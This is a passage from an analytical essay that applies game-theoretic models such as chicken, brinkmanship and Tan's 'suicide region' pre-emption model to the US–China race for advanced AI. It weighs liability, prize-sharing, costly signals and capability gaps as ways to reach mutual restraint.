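Brinkmanship makes a threat believable by threatening a chance of disaster instead of a certain one. Suppose one state is racing alone, with a payoff of 7, while the other has 3. The second state can't credibly threaten to join the race, because both would then get 1. But it could begin a project that it does not fully control, with some chance r of growing into a full race. The first state then expects 7 − 6r if it carries on and 6 if it agrees to mutual restraint, so it prefers the agreement if r is above one in six. The second state accepts an expected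 loss of 2r for a possible gain of 3. Brinkmanship could therefore bring about mutual restraint, but it could also force a rival that was already showing restraint to yield.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken played over thirteen days. Each day, the United States and the Soviet Union can concede or hold out. If neither concedes, nuclear war breaks out with a probability that starts at 1 per cent, passes through President Kennedy's estimate of about 20 per cent and rises sharply at the end. Each side knows how much it dreads war but not how much the other does. The side that dreads war more gives way sooner, so every day without a concession is evidence that the opponent is tough. By the last two days only the toughest would remain, and the chance of a concession falls just as the danger peaks.

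The cumulative risk of disaster in the model is nearly 60 per cent. This figure is rough because the daily risks are informed guesses and the model assumes that war was certain if nobody had conceded by the final day. There is firmer evidence for its account of how leaders lose control. The crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know was aboard, and a local Soviet commander shot down an American spy plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young adviser in one of the American working groups, put the chance of war at no more than 1 in 100 and later concluded that his seniors' much higher estimates had been right.

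### Whether a second racer adds more danger than the first

AI rivalry is chicken only if d exceeds c and g lies between them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models handle strategic dilemmas, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and uses chicken only for brinkmanship.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single loss of control is enough to endanger everyone, which suggests that a second careless project hardly matters. But they also compare a race among several powers to global Russian roulette, where each extra player adds another chance of disaster. These claims are compatible, because a single loss of control may be fatal and a second project still makes one more likely. Yet even the roulette comparison does not make the game chicken, because independent risks of a fixed size leave d slightly below c.

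The game is Chicken only if competition makes each project more reckless, and how much more depends on whether the projects would fail together. Suppose a lone racer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the two projects' risks are independent, d exceeds c once competition raises each project's risk above about 10.6 per cent. If both projects would fail for the same reasons, each project's risk has to exceed 20 per cent.

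The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and the arguments of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reason to think that competition adds some risk to AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials who fear falling behind to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, on the Cold War principle of "Better dead than Red". If competition doubled the risk of two independent projects from 10 to 20 per cent each, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 36 per cent. With g at 2, the game would then be chicken for any catastrophic loss L between about 7.7 and 20.

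The range has an upper limit because a government that fears losing control enough will not race even if its rival holds back. The game is Chicken when each government would accept the risk from one racing project but not from two.

Katzke and Futerman stress the danger of war, but that danger supports modelling the race as chicken only to the extent that two active programmes cause crises that one would not, such as clashes over sabotage or false alarms about a breakthrough.

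The model by Roussel and colleagues rules out chicken for any pair of states unless a catastrophe has a negative cost. But it fixes a racing project's risk at 15 per cent whether or not the other state races. If that risk rose with competition, chicken could appear, so the result is weak evidence against chicken.

### Whether a state could bear to yield

Even if a second racer adds a great deal of danger, a state will yield only if it can tolerate second place. In the chicken payoffs, second place is worth 2 and the state that yields gets 3. If a state expects the winner to dominate it and values second place below −6, its gain from racing exceeds d, which is 4, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect the loser, yielding looks much more bearable.

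There is a little evidence of how people respond to a rival's commitment. In September 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In chicken, a commitment that large should encourage the other side to hold back. But the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, took the announcement as a reason for the United States to keep going. This is one think tank's reaction, not a government's, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt better than chicken.

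The Soviet Union lost much less by yielding in 1962. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the Soviet Union remained a nuclear power. Dixit and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to conceding and a loss of up to 10 to nuclear war, and they estimate that only a tenth of possible leaders would never concede. If losing meant permanent subjection, that share would be much larger.

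Yielding also has to remove the danger. Dixit and colleagues point out that a state practising brinkmanship must be able to reverse course quickly once its opponent complies, or the opponent gains nothing by complying. Even in 1962 this was difficult. After Khrushchev announced the withdrawal, the American military chiefs still wanted to bomb the missile sites, and the two sides did not complete the deal until 20 November. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) count accidents and failures of self-control among the sources of risk, so a leader's decision to stop does not guarantee that everyone under his command will stop.

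In an AI race, the state that yields has no such power, because its rival's project continues and the remaining danger depends on how that project is run. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an extreme case of the AGI race, in which a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, which amounts to setting d at 0. In a nuclear standoff with a credible threat of retaliation, by contrast, waiting keeps both sides alive.

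That goes too far if the remaining developer would use its lead to be careful. It has reason to, since a catastrophe would ruin it too, but it may keep hurrying if it suspects that its rival has only paused or is working in secret. The state that yields would need to show that it had stopped, and the remaining developer would need to slow down in response. Chicken may therefore fit the earlier years of competition less well than a short crisis late in the race, when both governments can see a dangerous step coming and either can call it off.

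## Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone once the race is on

A state yields in a game of chicken because joining the race would make a catastrophe more likely. If its choice did not affect that likelihood, fear of even the worst catastrophe would give it no reason to yield. David Tan builds a model on this idea in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and concludes that once two states are racing to AGI, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow them down.

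### How the catastrophe cancels out

Economists usually expect uncertainty to delay an irreversible investment, because an investor who waits may learn something. For this reason, rivals in a patent race may both hold back for a time. But a company in a patent race risks only what it has invested, whereas a failure in Tan's model ruins both competitors.

The first state to deploy AGI becomes the leader, the other becomes the follower, and the game ends. A safe AGI is worth V to the leader, and deploying it costs I. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D, the loss that earlier sections called L. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

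Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both. A state that compares leading with following can therefore ignore it, and does better to lead whenever V is above I/π. This is the pre-emption threshold. (Pre-emption here means deploying first, not attacking.)

A state with no rival would get zero by not deploying, so it would deploy only if the leader's payoff were positive. This requires V to be above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, the survival threshold.

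With I at 1, π at 0.8 and D at 100, the pre-emption threshold is 1.25 and the survival threshold is 26.25. Suppose V is 10. The leader expects 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and the follower expects −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy prefers −13 to −20. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as D grows:

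| Cost of disaster to each state (D) | Pre-emption threshold | Survival threshold | Threshold that is best for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

The last column counts the disaster twice because both states suffer it. So even a state that waited until deployment was worth the risk to itself would deploy too early for the two states together.

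The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters a little because a disaster also destroys the prize. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the pre-emption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2.

Tan places the present race inside the suicide region and notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of existential risk. This is weak evidence, because governments that thought a disaster unlikely or the prize enormous would have done the same, and Tan estimates neither V nor D.

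The equations also leave out most of the fear of a rival's dominance. Tan writes that the follower loses its sovereignty, but in the model a follower whose rival deploys a safe AGI gets 0, the same as if nobody deploys, so the states are racing to win a prize. If domination lowered the follower's payoff by 10, the pre-emption threshold would fall from 1.25 to −8.75, and a state would deploy an AGI that was worthless to it just to stop its rival from going first. A shorter version of the argument, written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, relies more on this fear. In that version, states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. The cancellation doesn't depend on this comparison of the two fears.

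### The saviour premium

If the two projects are not equally safe, the disaster no longer cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading then has an extra advantage equal to D times the difference between the state's own probability of safety and its rival's. Tan calls this the saviour premium.

Even a tiny difference in perceived safety can lower the pre-emption threshold. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.79. If D is 100, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the threshold falls to zero. If D is 1,000, the threshold falls to −11.25, and such a state deploys sooner the more it fears disaster.

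Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of AI companies. Elon Musk, for example, presented xAI as a corrective to competitors whose systems he considered misaligned. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one is wrong, and a disaster becomes more likely if that one goes first. Even if a state is the safer one, hurrying helps only if its rival was about to deploy.

The premium can also be negative, so fear of disaster does restrain a state that thinks its rival is more careful. For example, a state that puts its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.9 has a threshold of 13.75, which rises with D.

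Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state accepts a risk of extinction to avoid a likelier threat to itself. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either a loss of control or a decisive Chinese advantage. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence to take the smaller risk.

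They are answering Nathan Sears, who argues that states concerned with survival should act against threats to humanity, since no state can outlive humanity. The example shows why a state might not do so, but it relies heavily on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The 20 per cent would then be a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. If winning brings no benefit beyond avoiding these outcomes, the United States should build only if it considers Chinese dominance at least 44 per cent as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton would have put the figure near zero. When scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity.

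The 20 per cent figure also applies only if the two governments have no agreement. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back, even if it thought dominance as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman can therefore use the example and still argue for cooperation.

### The risk that one's own choice adds

Tan's conclusion seems to contradict the models in which a large enough catastrophe makes restraint stable. He explains that Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to choose whether to race, while the countries he studies are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

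But in the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, racing is the better reply to a rival that races, however large the shared harm. The same is true in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, although the essay argues that worse doom favours restraint. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, and the chance of doom is 30 per cent. Against a rival that builds, a state gains 0.7 by building too, whether doom is worth −9 or −99. Doom affects the choice only if the rival pauses, because the state can then avoid it by pausing as well.

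In the notation of the four games, Tan's case is a racing rival with d at 0. A catastrophe restrains a state in proportion to the risk that its own choice adds. This added risk is the chance of disaster if the state deploys minus the chance if it waits, and the state should deploy if V is above:

(I + added risk × D)/π

The table applies this to a state whose own AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

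| If the state waits | Chance of disaster if it waits | Added risk | Threshold if D is 100 | Threshold if D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A less careful rival deploys | 30% | −10 points | −11.25 | −123.75 |
| An equally careful rival deploys | 20% | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| An equally careful rival deploys half the time | 10% | 10 points | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| The rival never deploys | 0% | 20 points | 26.25 | 251.25 |

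A larger disaster can therefore hasten deployment, delay it or make no difference. The survival threshold is the one that applies to a state whose rival will hold back. Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike has the same form, because waiting keeps the peace in that model.

### When waiting makes a difference

The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it will hold back, the threshold doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 when D is 100 and rises to 13.75 when D is 1,000. However, Tan's assumption is safer with more competitors. If each of five rivals independently has a 50 per cent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one deploys is 97 per cent.

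A rival may also respond to what a state does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology further, and a company that stops development still earns from what it has already built. Each company's rival may be rational, in which case it would stop on learning that the other had stopped, or it may be one that would never stop. If trust is low, meaning that each company thinks its rival would probably never stop, they race until disaster strikes, much as in Tan's model. With intermediate trust, they might stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

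A rival has to get news early enough to respond, but faster news can also do harm. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes the paper's explanation that each company would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring means a company loses less by waiting, which can undo an early halt. The halt becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

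Waiting may also improve safety. In Tan's model, the probability of safety, π, rises with research time, τ, as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. But the model calculates the follower's payoff from the leader's level of safety, as if the rival would deploy as soon as a state chose to wait. A state therefore cannot lower the danger by slowing down, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can. Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, so that π reaches 0.8 after about eight years. If the rival needs another year and keeps working on safety, the risk when it deploys will be 16.4 per cent instead of 20. With D at 100, that raises the threshold for deploying now from 1.25 to about 5.8, even though a state that waits loses the whole prize. If the rival is only a month behind, the threshold is about 1.7. Tan's argument is therefore much stronger in the last weeks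 of a race than in the years before.

A second project may add to the danger. Tan's game leaves this out because it ends with the first deployment. Suppose instead that the rival is certain to deploy and a state can deploy alongside it, with an even chance of winning the prize. If both systems would fail for the same reasons, the chance of disaster stays at 20 per cent, and joining is worthwhile once V is above 2.5. If their risks are independent, the chance rises to 36 per cent, and joining is worthwhile only if V is above about 53 (or about 503 if D is 1,000). Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a severe enough catastrophe makes a state pause even against a racing rival, because the state's own project adds some risk.

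### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan thinks voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One of his remedies is a penalty that only the leader pays, whenever its AGI proves unsafe, since a penalty on both states could cancel out. A penalty of 100 raises the pre-emption threshold from 1.25 to 26.25, and a penalty of 200 raises it to 51.25, the best level for the two states together. Tan therefore recommends a penalty of twice D.

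He admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage from global ruin, and that nobody would be left to collect a fine after extinction. He proposes that the leader pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The deposit could be much smaller than his formula suggests, because the formula applies the penalty only in the 20 per cent of cases in which the AGI is unsafe, whereas a leader that deployed without a certificate would always lose the deposit. A deposit of 40 would therefore have the same effect as a penalty of 200.

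Experiments with a private penalty give the idea some theoretical support. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a player's unsafe choices can make it lose its own earnings, but only if it wins. When the maximum chance of that loss is 10 or 60 per cent, unsafe play is an equilibrium in a simplified version of the game. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among four simple strategies is to start safely and then copy the opponent.

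If states paid the deposit, someone would have to hold it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* objects that Tan's remedies need an authority that can coerce states, and no authority has that power over the United States and China. Tan also concedes that a state might gladly forfeit its deposit in return for total dominance.

His other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize, which makes leading less attractive. With D at 100, a share of 25 per cent raises the pre-emption threshold only to 2.5, and 40 per cent raises it to 6.25. The threshold reaches 51.25 only when the follower gets about 49 per cent. With an equal split, neither state has any reason to go first.

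Safety research alone would have to be extraordinarily successful to replace such a generous share. The matchmaker paper proposes using fees from cooperating developers to speed up safety research until the suicide region disappears. By its formula, if the follower's share is 10 per cent and D is 100, the region disappears only once the chance of disaster falls to about 1 in 800. The proposal also fails if too much of the research makes AI more capable.

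In Gan's scenario with three companies, sharing the prize equally would lower the risk more than full liability would. Liability still works fairly well there, because each company's research adds to the danger.

Verification is less dependable in Tan's account. If inspections show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can safely wait until deployment is worth the risk. But once they show that one state is close, the other may rush to deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. He would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing.

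### Smaller disasters as warnings

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing. His examples are a market crash caused by trading software, a power system that cuts off hospitals, and an engineered pathogen. Many people hope that such an event would frighten governments into cooperating. It would make leaders expect a higher D, but D cancels out when they compare racing with holding back.

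But an accident might also persuade each government that the other had become more willing to hold back. A higher D would then start to restrain them both. The accident could also change their views of who is more careful. Suppose both governments put the safety of both projects at 0.8, and an accident in an American laboratory lowers their estimate of the American project to 0.7. With D at 100, the American threshold rises from 1.25 to about 15.7, while the Chinese threshold falls to −11.25. The accident would make the United States more cautious and give China a reason to hurry, unless Chinese developers used similar methods and concluded that their own system was just as dangerous.

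## Rivals who are unequal or fear different things

An accident that frightens one government more than the other can leave the two with payoffs from different games. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks. But a state's best reply depends only on its own payoffs, so a state with payoffs from one of the four standard games can face a state with payoffs from another.

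### Pairing the four games

| First state's game | Second state's game | Stable outcome | First state gets | Second state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both race | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | First races, second restrains | 7 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony | First races, second restrains | 7 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Chicken | No stable pair of fixed choices | – | – |
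| Stag hunt | Harmony | Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| Chicken | Harmony | First races, second restrains | 7 | 1 |

The two states in the first row may agree about every fact but differ on how bad a catastrophe would be. If both see a weakest-link risk of 10 per cent, a government that puts the loss from a catastrophe at 10 has a c of 1 and faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 30 has a c of 3 and faces a stag hunt. The more frightened government would hold back if its rival did. But the rival races whatever the other does, so the frightened government gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Because the risk is weakest-link, even a far greater fear of catastrophe would not change that choice, so one state's fear of losing control is not enough to stop a race.

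If the frightened state's own project adds enough to the danger, that state has the payoffs of chicken or harmony, and it holds back while its less frightened rival carries on. The total risk falls, but the rival gets a payoff of 7.

A stag-hunt state wants to match its rival and a chicken state wants to differ, so no pair of choices is stable. If both restrain, the chicken state starts racing. The stag-hunt state then races too, the chicken state backs down to avoid the danger of both racing, and the stag-hunt state returns to restraint, which starts the cycle again. For this to happen, the stag-hunt state must believe that the second racer adds less danger than the first, while the chicken state must believe it adds more. Governments that accept the same estimates of risk can't disagree in this way, however differently they value a catastrophe.

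The order of moves can matter more than the level of fear. Suppose the prisoner's-dilemma state in the first row has to choose first and cannot change its mind. If it holds back, the stag-hunt state will match it and both get 6. If it races, it gets 5, so it holds back. Nothing improves when the stag-hunt state goes first, because its rival would exploit its restraint. Similarly, a stag-hunt state and a chicken state reach mutual restraint only if the chicken state commits first. So the government that would be tempted to exploit the other's restraint should make the first irreversible move, although the more worried government is usually the one that volunteers.

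### Not knowing which rival one faces

A government has to guess which kind of rival it has. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), quoted in Wheeler (2008), the political scientist Andrew Kydd says that one side trusts another when it believes the other would rather return its cooperation than take advantage of it. In the terms used here, trust is the probability the government assigns to its rival having stag-hunt payoffs.

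A stag-hunt state that requires two-thirds confidence in its rival's restraint will race if it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to race. The rival might race because it has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, or because it has stag-hunt payoffs and doubts the first state. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, the first state will show restraint only if it thinks a stag-hunt rival is at least 89 per cent likely to do the same. If the chance is 40 per cent, the first state will race even if it is certain that a stag-hunt rival would show restraint. Two stag-hunt states that each see a 40 per cent chance that the other has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs will therefore both race, though each would have kept an agreement not to.

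*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) uses Athens and Sparta to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from two others. Sparta could mistrust Athens because it did not know whether Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. It could misperceive an Athenian move if a junior commander acted more aggressively than those leaders wished. The two could misunderstand each other if Sparta took a naval build-up as a threat while Athens assumed that Sparta saw it as routine. An AI company that trains a larger model than its government intended could cause a misperception. A government that delays a model and assumes its rival has noticed may cause a misunderstanding. Better monitoring would help with misperception and plain talk with misunderstanding, but neither would show whether a government would exploit its rival if it could do so safely.

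### What a signal has to cost

Promises can't show whether a state is trustworthy, since trustworthy and untrustworthy states would both make them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that costly signals can show this, provided trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The main example in his book is Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet power from Europe in steps that an expansionist leader would not have taken.

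Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the two-round game behind this argument. Each state makes a choice on a smaller issue, sees what the other did, and then chooses again on a larger one. The standard stag-hunt and prisoner's-dilemma payoffs fit this game well, because a state with either set of payoffs loses 2 if it shows restraint while the other races.

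Suppose each state thinks there is a one in three chance that the other has stag-hunt payoffs, and the issue in the first round is worth a fraction α of the issue in the second. Two stag-hunt states that both restrain in the first round recognise each other and restrain again in the second. A stag-hunt state that restrains first therefore gains α + 3 if its rival is also a stag-hunt state and loses 2α if it isn't, so restraint is worthwhile if α is no more than 1. A prisoner's-dilemma state could imitate this restraint in order to betray its rival later. It would gain a net 2 − α against a stag-hunt rival and lose 2α otherwise, so imitation is not worthwhile once α reaches 0.4. When α is between 0.4 and 1, restraint in the first round therefore proves that a state has stag-hunt payoffs.

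| Initial chance that the rival has stag-hunt payoffs | Smallest first issue that makes restraint convincing | Largest first issue on which a stag-hunt state will risk restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% of the second | 18% of the second |
| 33% | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 300% |

However low the initial trust, some first step will work. Deeper distrust calls for a smaller step, partly because an impostor is less likely to find anyone to betray.

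AGI makes the condition in the middle row hard to meet. If the second issue is who builds AGI first, postponing one generation of models is unlikely to be worth 40 per cent as much. A government that meant to race at the end could postpone without giving up much, and its rival would know that. Jervis's series of small bargains might solve this problem if each bargain were worth a sizeable fraction of the next and there were time for all of them.

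People also respond to such signals less than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money in 18 sessions. Players knew the chance that their opponent had stag-hunt payoffs. As Kydd's model implies, first-round cooperation was weak evidence of those payoffs when little was at stake. When the first issue was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round had stag-hunt payoffs, compared with nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of stag-hunt players did best when the first issue was of medium size. Even then, only about 40 per cent of these pairs cooperated in the second round, and the figure never passed 54 per cent when initial trust was high.

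Much of the shortfall came from excessive suspicion. In conditions where stag-hunt players should have cooperated at the start, they refused 43 per cent of the time. In one such condition, refusing earned them 65 cents on average, when cooperating would have earned 91. Players who refused identified their opponents correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people and not a rational response to anarchy. Experienced officials may judge opponents better than students do, but a single suspicious leader could be enough to make a sincere signal fail.

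A government may also not know which actions its rival would regard as cooperative. It might release a model's weights as a gift to the world, and its rival might see an attempt to make everyone depend on that government's technology. *Offsetting Uncertainty* presents a model in which this ignorance helps, because a state that can't tell what would look cooperative has little reason to fake it. The state pursues its real aims instead, and its rival can learn them from its behaviour. The argument applies best to early disputes over standards and openness, since both sides know what restraint looks like by the time the question is whether to stop a training run.

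### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues show that unequal strength can produce mismatched pairs even when both states fear a catastrophe equally. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. Each state loses C if there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, as before, if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

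Each state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between them, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). When σ is 0.1, a gap of 0.22 gives the leader a 90 per cent chance. Racing while the other state pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 at the same σ.

Let p be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, their formulas reduce to two thresholds:

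It pauses if its rival pauses when C is above 5.18(1 − p) − 1.

It pauses even if its rival races when C is above 19.73(1 − p) − 1.

At parity, these give the thresholds already quoted, 1.59 and 8.86. The table applies them to wider gaps. Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes, in column order, Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Trust decides | Both pause |
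|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.59 | Never | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| 60% | Below 2.11 | Never | 2.11 to 6.89 | Above 6.89 |
| 75% | Below 2.88 | Never | 2.88 to 3.93 | Above 3.93 |
| 90% | Below 0.97 | 0.97 to 3.66 | Never | Above 3.66 |
| 99% | Never | Below 4.13 | Never | Above 4.13 |

A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning still wins two thirds of the time if it pauses while the laggard races, and the total risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent instead of the 15 per cent if both race. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between 0.97 and 3.66, the leader has the preferences of a harmony game and the laggard those of a prisoner's dilemma. Just below that range, the leader would pause only if the laggard did, but the laggard won't, so both race.

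A large gap therefore makes mutual restraint harder to reach but easier to keep. At 90 per cent, both states pause only if C is above 3.66, while at parity they could do so from 1.59. But the unequal states would not need the mutual trust that a pause at parity requires, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does.

It also matters which state becomes more afraid. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs for later work, but each state's threshold can be compared with its own estimate of C. The 90 per cent leader would pause alongside a paused laggard even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the lost prize. The laggard has to be persuaded that C is above 3.66, so convincing it of the danger is the larger part of the task.

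These results depend heavily on what "pause" means. In this model, a state that pauses keeps developing AI safely and more slowly, and can still win. If a paused leader had no chance against a racing laggard, it would gain about 0.77 by racing too, regardless of C, and the outcome in which only the leader pauses would disappear. The model is therefore better evidence for careful development than for the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues want to defend.

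The results also depend on the survey-based risk of 15 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk and the smaller gain in speed that goes with it, the 90 per cent leader would pause alone for any C between 0.23 and 6.08. W also cannot exceed 1, so defeat is never worse than getting nothing. If being dominated were worth −1, the same range would run from 2.95 to 8.32. A government that dreads its rival's dominance must therefore fear catastrophe much more before it will pause.

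### Paying the laggard to wait

When C is 2 and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the laggard gains only 0.08 by racing but lowers the leader's payoff by 0.33. The leader could therefore offer the laggard enough to stop and still be better off. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a similar bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, where the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for pre-eminence are high, the bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals.

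The Leuven model suggests a reason to be careful about how far help narrows the gap. With C still at 2, the leader pauses alone if its chance of winning is above about 85 per cent. Between 58 and 85 per cent both sides race, and below 58 per cent mutual restraint becomes possible if they trust each other. Help that cut the leader's chance from 90 to 75 per cent would therefore start a race and triple the risk. The leader would do better to share discoveries that make the laggard richer or safer without bringing it closer to superintelligence, if it can tell which discoveries those are.

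### When a laggard cuts corners

In the Leuven model, a laggard never gives up if C is low enough, however far behind it falls. Its project can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so a hopeless attempt carries almost no risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* instead assumes that a weak attempt can fail and still cause a disaster, which gives a laggard with little chance of success good reason to wait.

States in that model have three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each period. They can deploy the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. The laggard barely understands the most powerful version it can build. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with much less risk (1 per cent instead of 11 per cent per attempt in one of the paper's illustrations). A hostile and fairly capable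 laggard therefore becomes less dangerous when it catches up. The paper compares such a laggard, before it catches up, to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating.

In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version if the risk per attempt is above about 20 per cent, but both do if it is below 17 per cent. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the chance of a disaster over the whole race. Further advances would reduce the danger, since both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions. Lowering enmity never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium, so it is a more dependable remedy than a partial technical fix.

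### What rivals know about the gap

A laggard may not know it is behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use Cold War cases to illustrate the effects of public and private knowledge.

In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force, which privately believed the Soviet Union was well ahead, pressed for a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik publicly demonstrated a Soviet lead, but a small one, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

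These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because a missile buildup has no winner and states had other reasons to join the treaty. The cases do suggest that boasting is a poor way to discourage a rival that is behind. A leader in AI that wants its rival to stop trying would have to show its lead convincingly, and it should do so only if the lead is large.

The best policy on openness may also change during the race. Public knowledge is the riskier kind when small leads are decisive, and they tend to become decisive only in the final stages. The race for the atomic bomb followed this course. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, secrecy and spending grew. Inspections that reveal how close the rivals are could therefore do harm late in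 a race if no agreement restrains the rivals, though enforcing an agreement requires the same information.

In the model, both states become less careful if the loser's project can also cause a disaster, because each then suffers a smaller share of the harm its own carelessness causes. When neither knows its own capability, enmity is at its maximum and the two projects matter equally, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's project mattered. A state that minds a disaster less also makes its rival less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect autocracies to mind less, because democracies tend to take more trouble to avoid casualties in war, but that is weak evidence of how a particular government would regard losing control of AI.

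## What Washington and Beijing appear to fear

A government's beliefs are hard to observe, but its words and actions are some evidence of which game it thinks it is playing, because each game implies different behaviour.

| Government's payoffs | If sure its rival will restrain | If sure its rival will race | What it gains by saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | That it will restrain if its rival does |
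| Stag hunt | Restrains | Races | That it will restrain if its rival does |
| Chicken | Races | Restrains | That nothing will stop it from racing |
| Harmony | Restrains | Restrains | That racing is dangerous for everyone |

The best test of what a government fears would be to give it convincing proof that its rival had stopped developing advanced AI, and see whether it stopped too. Nobody has run this test, since neither the United States nor China has stopped. Their statements are a poor substitute, because promises of restraint are easy to make.

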